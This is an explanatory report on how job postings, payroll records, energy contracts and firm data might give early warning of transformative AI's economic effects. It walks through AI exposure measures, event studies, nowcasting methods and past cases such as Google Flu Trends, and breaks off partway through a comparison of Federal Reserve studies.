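# Job Postings, Contracts and Firm Data as Early Signals of Transformative AI

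## What the signals are supposed to detect

Research on early signals of transformative AI looks for signs of large economic change in records that come out sooner than official statistics or show finer detail, such as job advertisements, payroll files, layoff notices, firms' purchases of AI, electricity contracts and company accounts. Statistical agencies tend to publish late and in broad categories. The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covered 850,000 firms in 2018, and a finished dataset generally takes a year or more to prepare, according to the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A large effect on jobs could be well under way by then.

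Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker*, which uses nearly the same definition, showed no decisive evidence of it in July 2026. Either a capability jump or an automation wave could be a sign of it. A capability jump is a sudden large gain in what AI systems can do, whether or not firms use it yet. An automation wave is a rapid, broad replacement of human work by AI across many firms.

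AI could become much more capable without affecting the economy, and it could transform the economy without becoming more capable. A laboratory could train a far stronger model and keep it in-house for months, with no effect on payrolls. Firms could also spend years fitting existing models into their billing and customer service, and cut many clerical jobs without any new model. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) expected the economic effect of language models to keep growing even if developers added no new capabilities. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 from Claude's developer, Anthropic, has separate settings for how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. A data source can therefore give good early warning of one change and be useless for detecting the other.

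### The expected order of events

Economists call an indicator leading, coincident or lagging depending on whether it moves before, with or after the thing it is meant to track. The label depends on the target. Data-centre construction leads growth in computing power, because builders put up the shell before anyone installs servers, but it lags the decision to invest. It gives little idea of when a bank might stop hiring analysts.

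For AI, Soto, Thieu and Allen's Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026) gives the clearest statement of the expected sequence. The sequence starts with capabilities and costs, because AI systems have to do economically useful work at an affordable price before much else can follow. One measure of capability is the task horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that a model completes at a set success rate, often 50%. That horizon has been doubling every several months.

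But a feasible use of AI can still be far from deployment. A firm has to pay once to fit AI into its own systems, a cost outsiders can hardly observe, and then pay for every use.

The note next tracks investment and adoption through the capital spending of large technology companies, data-centre construction, and the share of firms that report using AI in a Census survey run every two weeks. Productivity and jobs come last. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues judged that the US economy was still in the buildout phase, with capabilities and investment rising fast while effects on work remained concentrated in a few places.

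The sequence is based on the history of general-purpose technologies, inventions such as steam power that spread through the whole economy. It is a sensible default, though there may be exceptions. Changes within the last stage also seem to follow an order. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If that holds generally, job postings should fall before layoff notices rise, and unemployment should rise later still.

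A single firm far ahead of the rest might show the pattern first. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) present their own employer as such a case in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. But an AI developer that has rebuilt its work around its own product may be a poor guide to what will happen at a hospital or an insurer.

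The table shows where the main sources fall on this chain. The delays are approximate, and for private data they depend on when the owner chooses to release it.

| Source | Place in the sequence | Rough publication delay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy contracts and interconnection queues (lists of projects asking to join an electricity grid) | Investment, before the computing capacity exists | Days to months; companies disclose only some contracts |
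| Purchases of AI by firms and governments | Adoption | Weeks, or a quarter or more for company filings |
| Job postings | Start of the jobs stage | Days to weeks |
| Payroll records | Jobs stage, as people join and leave | Weeks to months |
| Layoff notices and announcements | Jobs stage, usually after hiring slows | Little or none; US law makes many large employers give 60 days' notice |
| Firm productivity data | End of the sequence | About a quarter for listed companies, a year or more for large official surveys |

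A series that moves six months before layoffs but reaches researchers four months late gives two months' warning. Nowcasting, which estimates the present value of a slow official statistic from faster data, can recover some of the lost time. None of these sources directly measures what AI systems can do. Energy contracts come closest, because large training runs need power, but the same power can serve ordinary customers. A laboratory could also make a capability jump on computers it already owns without changing any indicator in the table.

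### Why totals can miss the change

Most of these sources are microdata, meaning records of individual firms, jobs, workers or contracts, which researchers can sort by occupation or age. Official totals combine everyone, so a sharp change in a few occupations may not show up in them.

In a March 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic considered what would happen if unemployment doubled from 3% to 6% among the quarter of US workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. For those workers, that would be a slump on the scale of the Great Recession of 2007–2009, when the national rate doubled from 5% to 10%. But it would add only about three quarters of a point to the national rate, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary mild slowdown. Job losses would have to be enormous to be unmistakable in the national rate. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, it would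 rise from 4% to 13%.

Changes in hiring are even harder to see in unemployment figures. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and if they go back to university, the official definition of unemployment leaves them out. Anthropic found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, while the rate at which young people started jobs in those occupations had fallen 14% since 2022. The fall was only just statistically significant.

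### AI exposure

Sorting workers by how much AI might affect them requires a score for each occupation. This score, called AI exposure, is the share of the occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that people already use it for. Nearly every measure starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation.

Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators and the model GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task counts as directly exposed (E1) if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. It counts as E2 if it would need extra software built on top of the model, and as E0 if neither would do. The score that later studies mostly use is

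β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks in each class. On this measure, 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. A high β can mean that AI will replace a worker or that it will make the worker faster, since the measure does not separate the two. The authors also called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and conceded that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations.

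Anthropic's alternative, observed exposure, adds evidence of use by sorting anonymised Claude conversations by O\*NET task. A task scores zero unless the conversations include enough work-related use of Claude for it and Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5. Other tasks score between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores where people hand the work over entirely than where they work alongside the model. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time spent on each task.

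Data entry keyers show why the weighting matters. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on Claude use, found Claude use for only two of the occupation's nine tasks, so a plain count would put exposure at 22%. But one of those two tasks, entering data from source documents, takes up more of the day than any other, and Claude usually succeeds at it. In the March study, the time-weighted score was 67%. Since no task can score above 1, covered tasks must fill at least two thirds of a keyer's working time. For microbiologists, the plain count overstates exposure, because Claude covered half their tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time.

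Theoretical and observed measures of AI exposure can differ widely. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use covered 33%. Tracking this gap is a reasonable way to follow adoption, since it may close as firms adopt AI, although some of it may reflect law or habit. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had seen no one use Claude for it.

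How much to trust the rating approach's scores depends heavily on the 0.5 weight that its formula gives to E2. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the GPT-4 ratings to recalculate the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with a weight of zero on E2, 36.2 million with a weight of one half, and 74.1 million with a weight of one. No data can determine the right weight, because it reflects how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

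Usage logs have a different problem, because the people who use one company's AI do not represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ran the same regression on the same US census data ten times, changing only the usage logs behind the exposure score. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. Swapping Claude's consumer logs for its enterprise logs reversed the sign. Reweighting the Anthropic-based score to match the actual mix of occupations removed 93% of the estimated effect.

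A third option is to ask workers directly, as Anthropic (2026) did with about 9,700 Claude users. Respondents estimated that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed figure for their occupations. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of US employees, so the survey has much of the same bias as the logs. A finding about "exposed workers" is credible only if it holds under more than one exposure measure.

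### The event study

To distinguish the effects of AI from other changes, researchers usually run an event study, which compares groups with higher and lower AI exposure scores in each period before and after a dated event. The event is typically OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The invented figures below show employment in two kinds of occupation, with 2022 set to 100. The gap is exposed employment minus unexposed employment.

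| Year | Unexposed | Exposed, case A | Gap, case A | Exposed, case B | Gap, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 100 | +6 |
| 2020 | 96 | 97 | +1 | 100 | +4 |
| 2021 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 100 | +2 |
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2023 | 102 | 100 | −2 | 100 | −2 |
| 2024 | 104 | 100 | −4 | 100 | −4 |
| 2025 | 106 | 100 | −6 | 100 | −6 |

The two cases are identical after 2022, so a study that began that year would report the same damage in both. In case A, the exposed occupations stayed within about a point of the others until something happened around 2022 and they stalled. In case B, they had already stalled by 2019, and the gap widened by two points a year both before and after the event. A gap between the compared groups that was already opening before the event is called a pre-trend, and here it means that ChatGPT probably has little to do with the result. The pre-trend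 test checks whether the gaps in the years before the event differ from zero by more than chance would produce.

A sample with few workers can pass the test despite a real pre-trend, because the margin of error may be wide enough to hide it. Passing also does not rule out another shock that arrived at about the same time, such as the steep rise in interest rates in 2022. The pandemic makes the groups harder to compare in the earlier years too, because unemployment in 2020 rose much more among less exposed workers, who more often work in person.

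An event study measures differences between groups, so it can miss a transformative change that affects all groups equally. If a very broad automation wave took 20 points off both columns of case A in 2025, the gap would still be −6. Anthropic acknowledges that, with its own version, it would not attribute a parallel rise in everyone's unemployment to AI. The method therefore suits the early phase, when AI affects some occupations and not others, and becomes less useful as the effects spread.

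### Four questions for every source

No source escapes all of these problems, and four questions help to decide how much weight each one can bear.

- How early does it move? What counts is the lead over the event in question, less the publication delay.
- Whom does it cover? Online postings and payroll files over-represent larger, more digital firms and middle-to-higher-skilled jobs. Early on that can help, because AI use has concentrated there: in 2021, 4.8% of US businesses used AI, against 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees. It is a bad basis for claims about the whole workforce.
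- What else could move it? Interest rates, trade policy and the ordinary business cycle all affect hiring, and they rarely hit every occupation equally.
- Who could distort it? Companies decide whether to share their records. If those that cut jobs after adopting AI tend to keep quiet, as the American Economic Association's summary warns they might, research on the remaining firms will find less displacement than there is.

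## Earlier attempts to read the economy from private data

Economists have spent decades estimating slow official statistics from faster data, much of it private. Their successes and failures are a good guide to how far to trust early signals of AI's effects. They usually estimate GDP. The United States and Britain publish a first figure about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area takes two or three weeks longer, so a central bank setting interest rates in March has no official figure for growth in the current quarter. Nowcasting estimates that growth from data already available.

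### How a nowcast works

The traditional tool is the bridge equation, a regression that links a monthly series to quarterly GDP. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, a survey of the field, give its basic form. In words, it is

GDP growth = α + β × (monthly series, averaged over the quarter) + error

The forecaster estimates α and β from past quarters, then combines the available months with a simple forecast of the missing ones, based on the series' own history, to calculate GDP growth.

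Suppose past data give α = 1 and β = 5 for factory output. In late March, output growth is known for January (0.3%) and February (0.1%), and the simple forecast for March is 0.2%. The three-month average is 0.2%, so the nowcast for GDP growth is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2%. If March growth turns out to be −0.4%, the average drops to zero and the nowcast to 1%.

Central banks have long used bridge equations, but these become awkward when a forecaster follows many series. If factory output points to growth and a business survey points to a slump, separate equations give two forecasts and no rule for combining them. The equations also give no measure of how surprising a new figure is given the others, because no single model covers all the series.

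The dynamic factor model deals with both problems. It treats a large number of monthly series as noisy readings of a few hidden factors, which together stand for the state of the economy:

xₜ = μ + Λfₜ + eₜ

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the first equation, xₜ contains the values of all the series in month t, μ their averages, and fₜ the hidden factors. Λ is a table of weights, called loadings, that show how strongly each series responds to each factor. eₜ captures anything specific to one series, such as the effect of a strike that stops a few factories. The second equation describes how the factors carry over from month to month, with uₜ as the new shocks. A final regression, in effect another bridge equation, estimates GDP growth from the factors.

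Forecasters estimate the factors with the Kalman filter, a procedure that revises an estimate each time a new figure arrives. Agencies release data on different dates, so on any given day some series run up to this month and others stop a month or two back. The filter copes with these gaps by treating a missing figure as infinitely noisy, which gives it no weight. When a figure does arrive, the revision follows a simple rule:

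change in nowcast = weight × (released figure − model's forecast of that figure)

Bańbura and colleagues call the part in brackets the "news". If a release matches the model's forecast, the nowcast doesn't change, however good or bad the figure looks.

A made-up economy with one factor, f, shows where the weights come from. Before any data arrive, f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and GDP growth is 2 + 1.5f. A business survey equals f plus noise with a variance of 1. Payroll growth, measured against its normal level, equals f plus noise with a variance of 0.5. The filter splits each surprise between the factor and the noise in proportion to their variances. For the survey, the factor's share is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so each point above expectations raises the GDP estimate by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The survey also halves the factor's variance to 0.5, so when the payroll figure arrives, the factor's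 share is again 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

| Release | Model's forecast | Actual figure | News | Weight | GDP nowcast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | | 2.0% |
| Business survey | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.75 | 1.4% |
| Payrolls | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.75 | 1.6% |

The payroll figure was below normal, but the nowcast rose because the model had forecast an even lower figure after the bad survey. Even a precise series can add little when it arrives late. Payrolls are the more precise series in this example, and their weight would have been 1.0 if they had come out first.

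### How accurate nowcasts of GDP are

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, found the same effect in real data. They fed about 200 US monthly series into a model with two factors and tested it on the years 1995 to 2004, updating the estimate after each group of releases. Industrial production arrived too late in the month to improve the estimate. The most useful group contained the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's business survey, the first release to cover the current month.

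The gains were modest. In the first month of a quarter, the nowcast was less accurate than assuming constant growth. It became more accurate only when the second month's jobs report came out, with the first hard data on the quarter. For later quarters, neither the model nor a panel of professional forecasters did better than the constant-growth assumption.

The test was also slightly easier than real life. Complete vintages, meaning the data as they stood on a given date before later revisions, did not exist for all 200 series, so Giannone and colleagues used figures from March 2005 and imitated only the release dates. When they used the original GDP vintages instead, the results were much the same.

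In the second half of the 1990s, US productivity boomed, and both professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff underestimated growth. The factor model had no such bias, presumably because its estimates moved with the incoming data, while the human forecasters held on to older beliefs about how fast the economy could grow. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect a technological boom early, although the model did not show what was causing the growth.

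Adding faster data does not always improve a nowcast. Bańbura and colleagues tested a 24-series model using the data available at each point from 1995 to 2010. The model's five daily financial series, which included share and oil prices, did not make its GDP estimate more accurate.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of a nowcast from private data is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published this figure weekly, with a delay of one to two weeks.

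Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, took weekly counts of 50 million common Google searches and tested each search against the CDC's flu figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the searches by fit and found that the top 45 combined gave the best match. The final model's only input was the share of all searches that those 45 made up. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the years used to fit it, and 0.97 over 42 later weeks held out from the fitting.

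All 45 searches looked related to flu. But the team chose them from 50 million candidates using only 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. With so many candidates, some were bound to match the flu data only because they also rose in winter. "High school basketball" was in the top 100, and accuracy fell steeply when the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". The held-back weeks were a weak check against this, because they covered little more than one flu season and a search that merely followed the calendar would pass.

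Google Flu Trends then missed the first US wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. Google updated the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure and peaked three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

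Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that a scare might lead healthy people to search for flu and inflate the estimates. A scare may have contributed in 2012–13, but one bad winter can't explain two years of overestimates. Google's repeated changes to its search engine are a likelier cause. It announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. The model relied on a fixed relationship between searches and illness, but Google had commercial reasons to keep changing how people searched.

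The errors were also avoidable, because the correct figures were still published, though late. In a comparison covering these years, Google's estimates missed by an average of 0.49 percentage points, a projection from old CDC figures by 0.31, and a combination of the two by 0.23. Adding the search data cut the error of the CDC projection by about a quarter, so the search data did contain useful information.

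For a fairer comparison, Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, judged both Google's estimates and the CDC's first releases against the CDC's final numbers, since the CDC revises its figures for weeks. Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first releases with 2012–13 left out, and more than 30 times as large in 2012–13. They then corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first releases. They developed the correction after the service had closed in 2015, knowing where it had gone wrong, but the correction uses only data that were available at the time.

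### Newspaper job advertisements

Economists used job advertisements to measure the labour market decades before the official survey of vacancies, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which dates from December 2000. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, published the Help-Wanted Index. According to its *HWOL Index Declining*, the index began in 1951 as a monthly count of classified job advertisements in 51 newspapers, one for each of 51 cities.

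Job advertisements seem to contain an early signal. Bi, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues (2026) measured hiring efforts from 1900 to 1938 using about 5 million scanned advertisements from five US newspapers, and found that advertising fell sharply at the start of recessions. The Conference Board says that its later index of online job advertisements also turned before employment did. In February 2008, the index was already lower than a year earlier, while employment was still higher. Two years later, the index was growing again while employment was still below its level of the year before. This account comes from the index's publisher and covers a single recession, but it fits the newspaper evidence.

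The number of job advertisements can change when the number of vacancies does not. The San Francisco Fed's *Help-Wanted Advertising and Job Vacancies* gives two examples. Equal employment opportunity laws raised newspaper job advertising in the 1960s and 1970s, and the internet later drew advertisements away from newspapers.

The move of job ads from newspapers to websites made it harder to measure the fall in job openings during the 2001 recession. Between December 2000 and November 2001, the Help-Wanted Index, which counted newspaper ads, fell 42%, while the official job openings rate fell 30%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2004) thought that some of the gap might come from differences in what the two measures cover, and some from employers switching to websites. An analyst using only the newspaper index would have correctly seen that openings were falling but overstated the fall by about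 two fifths.

Barnichon repaired the series by building a composite index. He attributed the long decline in newspaper advertising from the mid-1990s to the move online, estimated the share of advertisements still in print, and scaled the index accordingly. The Conference Board had switched to counting online advertisements in 2005, but that series also had problems. Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, compared it with the official survey and examined price rises on Craigslist, a large classified-advertising site, as a source of distortion. By 2017, Barnichon had stopped using advertisements for any date after early 2001 because the online and official series had diverged.

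The price of advertising seems to have mattered much less in the newspaper era. Bi and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in the cost of an advertisement reduced advertising by only about 0.9%. Using a consistent measure of vacancies, they also found that the relationship between vacancies and unemployment was nearly the same before and after the Second World War, which suggests that the economics of hiring have changed less than the ways of measuring it. Researchers using today's databases of online postings need to check whether employers have changed how many people they want to hire or only where and how they advertise.

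### Payroll companies and the pandemic

ADP measures employment more directly because it runs payrolls for roughly a fifth of US private-sector workers. Its monthly jobs estimate normally comes out two days before the government's. Researchers now also use its records to study young workers and AI.

ADP's records and the government's survey are both large samples of the same workforce, and each has its own errors. If those errors are independent and about the same size, averaging the two sources halves the error variance and cuts the typical error by about 30%. Economists at the Federal Reserve built their own employment series from ADP's records and combined it with the official one in a model much like those above, with true employment growth as the hidden factor. The best estimate gave the two series about equal weight, and it would have been worse with either one alone. The ADP series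 also helped to predict later official figures.

The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast, which started in April 2016 and publishes a new GDP estimate each week, also uses ADP's figures, as one of its 35 data series. The bank suspended it in September 2021 because extreme swings in the data during the pandemic had made the model very hard to estimate.

Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe the redesigned model in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* and report how it would have performed in earlier years, given the data available each week. They let the size of shocks vary over time, allowed for one-off outliers, and added a slowly changing trend for long-run growth. They also added a fifth factor, for Covid, that operates only from March to September 2020.

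Even with that factor, the reconstructed nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 swung widely. On 3 April it showed GDP growing at an annual rate of −2.2%. Two weeks later, very weak manufacturing surveys had lowered it to −16.4%, well before any official GDP figure was available. In early May, the April payroll figures from the government and ADP were so far below the model's forecasts that the nowcast fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The final estimate was about −36%, close to the first official figure of −32.9%.

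The fast data showed the direction early, but its estimates of the magnitude were useless for several weeks. A likely reason is that jobs and output had stopped moving together in the usual way. Many of the people who lost work had low-paid jobs in restaurants, hotels and shops, so employment fell by more than output did. The model's margins of error were also far too narrow. In April, the range meant to contain the true figure about two thirds of the time was just 6.5 points wide, shortly before the central estimate moved by more than 100.

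ADP first estimated a loss of nearly 2.8 million jobs for May 2020, but two days later the government reported a gain of 2.5 million. The following month, ADP revised its estimate to a gain of about 3 million. The error may not have come from the payroll records themselves, because ADP's published estimate at the time came from a statistical model that combined them with other data.

Researchers also built trackers in the spring of 2020 from card payments, payroll processors and staff-scheduling software. These trackers showed the collapse in March, weeks before the government published its April jobs report on 8 May. Some also showed things that official statistics could not. For example, Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, used its Economic Tracker to link much of the fall in spending to better-off households, who stopped buying services in person.

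Unrepresentative samples could mislead, though. Homebase sells scheduling software, mostly to small restaurants and shops. Hours worked at its customers fell by more than half in a few weeks, several times the roughly 15% drop in total US payroll jobs. The data were probably accurate for those businesses, but small restaurants were among the worst-hit employers. Data from a provider that serves mostly software companies could mislead about AI in the same way.

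The New York Fed (2023) relaunched its nowcast of GDP growth on 8 September 2023, and its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* was still updating it in August 2026. The new model is slightly more accurate than the old one in ordinary years. From 2006 to 2019, its last estimate before each GDP release would typically have missed by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the old model. From late 2020 to early 2023, the typical miss was 2.8 points, and the estimates made a month earlier were slightly closer. For the first quarter of 2022, its final estimate was 4.1% growth, but the first official figure was −1.4%.

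Nowcasts can also be wrong in more familiar kinds of recession. On 10 October 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, the reconstructed nowcast of growth for that quarter rose to 2.7% because import prices had come in lower than forecast, which raises this model's growth estimate. The first official figure was −3.8%, later revised to −6.3%.

### Nothing to train on

Fast data have worked best when official figures came out often enough for people to catch and fix errors, as with the CDC's weekly flu reports and the government's monthly job counts. The link between the fast series and the official one also had to stay stable, and it changed when Google redesigned its search results and when employers moved their job ads out of newspapers. Forecasters therefore need to re-estimate their models regularly, as the New York Fed does every quarter. Google kept using its 2009 update of Flu Trends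 until August 2013, despite two years of overestimates.

Transformative AI fails the first condition outright, because it has never happened. The weight formula shows why this is such a problem. For a single new figure, it is

weight = covariance of the target with the news ÷ variance of the news

In the made-up example, the survey's covariance with GDP was 1.5 and the variance of its news was 2, which gives the weight of 0.75. The variance is fairly easy to estimate for any series with a decent history, so a researcher can work out how unusual a 30% quarterly fall in programmer postings would be. The covariance has to be estimated from past occasions when both the series and the target moved. Nobody has seen postings, payrolls or electricity contracts move during an automation wave, so researchers have to judge how much a fall in postings should raise their estimate of one.

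The earlier failures show that models tend to miss new kinds of events. Google's flu model was trained on ordinary winters and missed a pandemic that began in spring. The New York Fed's economists could add a Covid factor to their model only after Covid had arrived. Longer histories help a bit. Bi and colleagues' advertisements cover more recessions than modern series do, including the Great Depression, but a model trained on them can learn only what a recession looks like.

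A reasonable reply is to predict outcomes that can be checked sooner, such as hiring in one occupation. An analyst could use job postings in March to predict how many people will start customer-service jobs by June, compare the prediction with the government's household survey, and repeat the exercise each month. Three years would provide 36 tests. If the relationship between postings and hiring changed, the analyst could detect the change and re-estimate the relationship.

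This reply seems right, and it is probably the best use of these data at the moment. Each test would be noisy, though, as Anthropic's borderline result for young workers suggests, because few people in any survey start a job in a particular occupation in a given month. A correct prediction that hiring will fall also wouldn't show that AI caused the fall, since job advertising dropped at the start of recessions long before computers were in use.

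The larger gap is between one occupation and the whole economy. A reliable nowcast of customer-service hiring would not establish that an automation wave was under way, because that inference requires an assumption about how effects spread between occupations. Researchers could test that assumption one occupation at a time. If a fall in postings preceded a fall in employment among programmers, they could write down in advance what the same pattern should look like for customer service or bookkeeping, then check whether it appeared. Several successes in a row would make the wider inference more believable, and failures would also be informative if researchers published them.

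Job postings could still stop tracking hiring as AI spreads. If firms use AI to write advertisements and sort applicants, posting a vacancy takes less work, and the number of postings may rise while hiring falls. Analysts would have the same problem they had with newspaper advertisements, and would need the official count of hires to notice it.

Nearer targets are harder to find for a capability jump. Outside testers can score a model once they have access to it, so a nowcast of the best public models could be checked every few months. But the models that matter most for early warning are those that laboratories have not released, and no one regularly publishes a figure for them.

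## Job postings: one database, conflicting answers

Most US research on AI and job advertisements uses one commercial database, owned by the labour-market data company Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass). In 2026, economists in three parts of the Federal Reserve System used it to look for effects of AI. The New York Fed's team concluded that AI was not the main reason hiring had slowed. The Dallas Fed's team found clear losses in jobs that AI can automate, and a team at the Board of Governors found no effect on total postings. These results conflict less than they seem to, and most of the remaining disagreement is about what happened before ChatGPT's release.

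### From advertisement to data point

Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains how the company turns an advertisement into data. Lightcast has collected postings from over 220,000 job boards and company websites. A program built for each site revisits it and copies new advertisements. On sites that post daily, an advertisement takes about 36 hours to reach the database.

The same job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of what it collects as duplicates. It treats advertisements as the same posting if the job title, company and location match within 60 days. After that, a repeat counts as new, so a job advertised all year could count six times. When workers are scarce, employers probably advertise each job for longer, so the count may rise faster than the number of jobs. The boom in technology hiring after the pandemic, and the slump that followed,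 may therefore look somewhat larger in these data than they were.

Lightcast then assigns each posting an occupation, using fixed rules first and a machine-learning model where no rule applies. Every month it reruns its latest software over the whole archive, so when it added a skill called "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could tag old postings too. This gives researchers a consistent history, but it doesn't preserve the data as they looked at the time. A decline that looks obvious in today's version of the 2022 data may have been harder to see in 2022.

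Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, publishes a rival measure based on postings that employers place on the site directly and others that Indeed copies from elsewhere. Its index, updated weekly, gives the percentage change in postings since 1 February 2020, seasonally adjusted and averaged over seven days. Lightcast studies usually count new postings, while Indeed's index tracks the number on display. If employers suddenly halved their new postings, the Lightcast count would halve immediately, but Indeed's would fall gradually over several weeks as old postings expired.

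Both companies count advertisements rather than vacancies. Lightcast describes postings as recruitment marketing by employers who are "purportedly" trying to fill a job. Some employers leave an advertisement up after they have hired someone, or advertise only to collect CVs for later. A call centre might hire 50 people from one advertisement, and some employers never advertise online. Lightcast's data especially under-represent manual work, including farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. The company also filters out some trucking and gig-work advertisements as spam.

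### Three Federal Reserve studies

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (May 2026) is a national event study by three New York Fed economists, published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog. It classifies an occupation as highly exposed if its Anthropic observed exposure score is at least 0.2. That is a low threshold, but high scores are rare. About 40% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, and fewer than 10% were in occupations that scored 0.4 or more.

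For each quarter from 2018 to 2025, the team compared the gap in postings between exposed and other occupations with the gap in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The model controlled for permanent differences between occupations and for national swings in hiring, and gave more weight to occupations with more vacancies in 2019.

Postings in occupations exposed to AI fell relative to those in other occupations, but the gap began to open before 2022, didn't widen faster after ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after 2023. If AI had been steadily replacing people in these jobs, the gap should have kept growing as the models improved. The team concluded that AI may have contributed to the slowdown but was not its main cause.

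The New York economists also found no lasting difference between junior and senior postings within exposed occupations. Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores in *Looking for the Ladder* and likewise found that junior and senior postings fell in parallel. But both teams relied on Lightcast's seniority labels, and Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the wording is clear. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million postings from the database and found that 87% had neither label. Both teams could therefore have missed a fall in entry-level hiring among the unlabeled postings.

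*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, the Dallas Fed study by Dodini and Smith (September 2026), compares Texas occupations only within the same industry, so a bank's programmers would be compared with its tellers and not with builders. It also measures exposure on a continuous scale. For every extra 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by early 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole country, so the choice of Texas doesn't explain the disagreement with New York.

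Dodini and Smith then checked whether new firms with few staff, or the closure of old ones, accounted for the drop, but neither seems to have mattered much. Among firms that advertised throughout the period, the more exposed ones had cut postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and 8–9% by early 2026. They also shifted their remaining advertisements towards occupations that AI is less able to automate.

Ten points is a large difference on this scale. The average in their firm data is only about 4 points, judging by their description of a 2-point fall as nearly half the average. A medical records technician scores nearly 5, which would mean about 4% fewer postings by early 2025 than for a similar job with no exposure.

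From these estimates, Dodini and Smith calculated that AI reduced total Texas postings by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. The calculation assumes that AI did not change demand for unexposed jobs, which a comparison between groups cannot establish. If companies spent their savings from AI on hiring more electricians, for example, the true loss would be smaller.

In March 2026, Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board note, asked whether employers that adopt AI advertise fewer jobs overall. Their regression was

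log(postings) = α + β × (AI adoption k months earlier) + controls + month effects + error

with k set at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. They measured adoption by industry, as the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI or planned to. They also measured it by firm, as the share of a firm's own advertisements that asked for AI or machine-learning experience. Their data ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

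Nearly all the estimates of β were positive or close to zero. The firm-level estimates, which cover more than a million firms, would imply that AI raised postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13%. Liu and Webber treat this increase as zero and don't claim that adoption caused it.

The industry results are less decisive. With a six-month lag, β for current AI use was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.19. When 10% of businesses use AI, the margin of error runs from a 4% fall in postings to a 3% rise, which includes Dodini and Smith's 2.6% fall. At the other three lags, the margin excludes a fall that large.

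### Why the results differ

| | Liberty Street Economics | Dodini and Smith | Liu and Webber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Anthropic-based exposure, split at 0.2 | Anthropic-based exposure, sliding scale | Adoption by industry or firm |
| Outcome | Postings by occupation | Postings by occupation and industry, and by firm | All postings of each firm |
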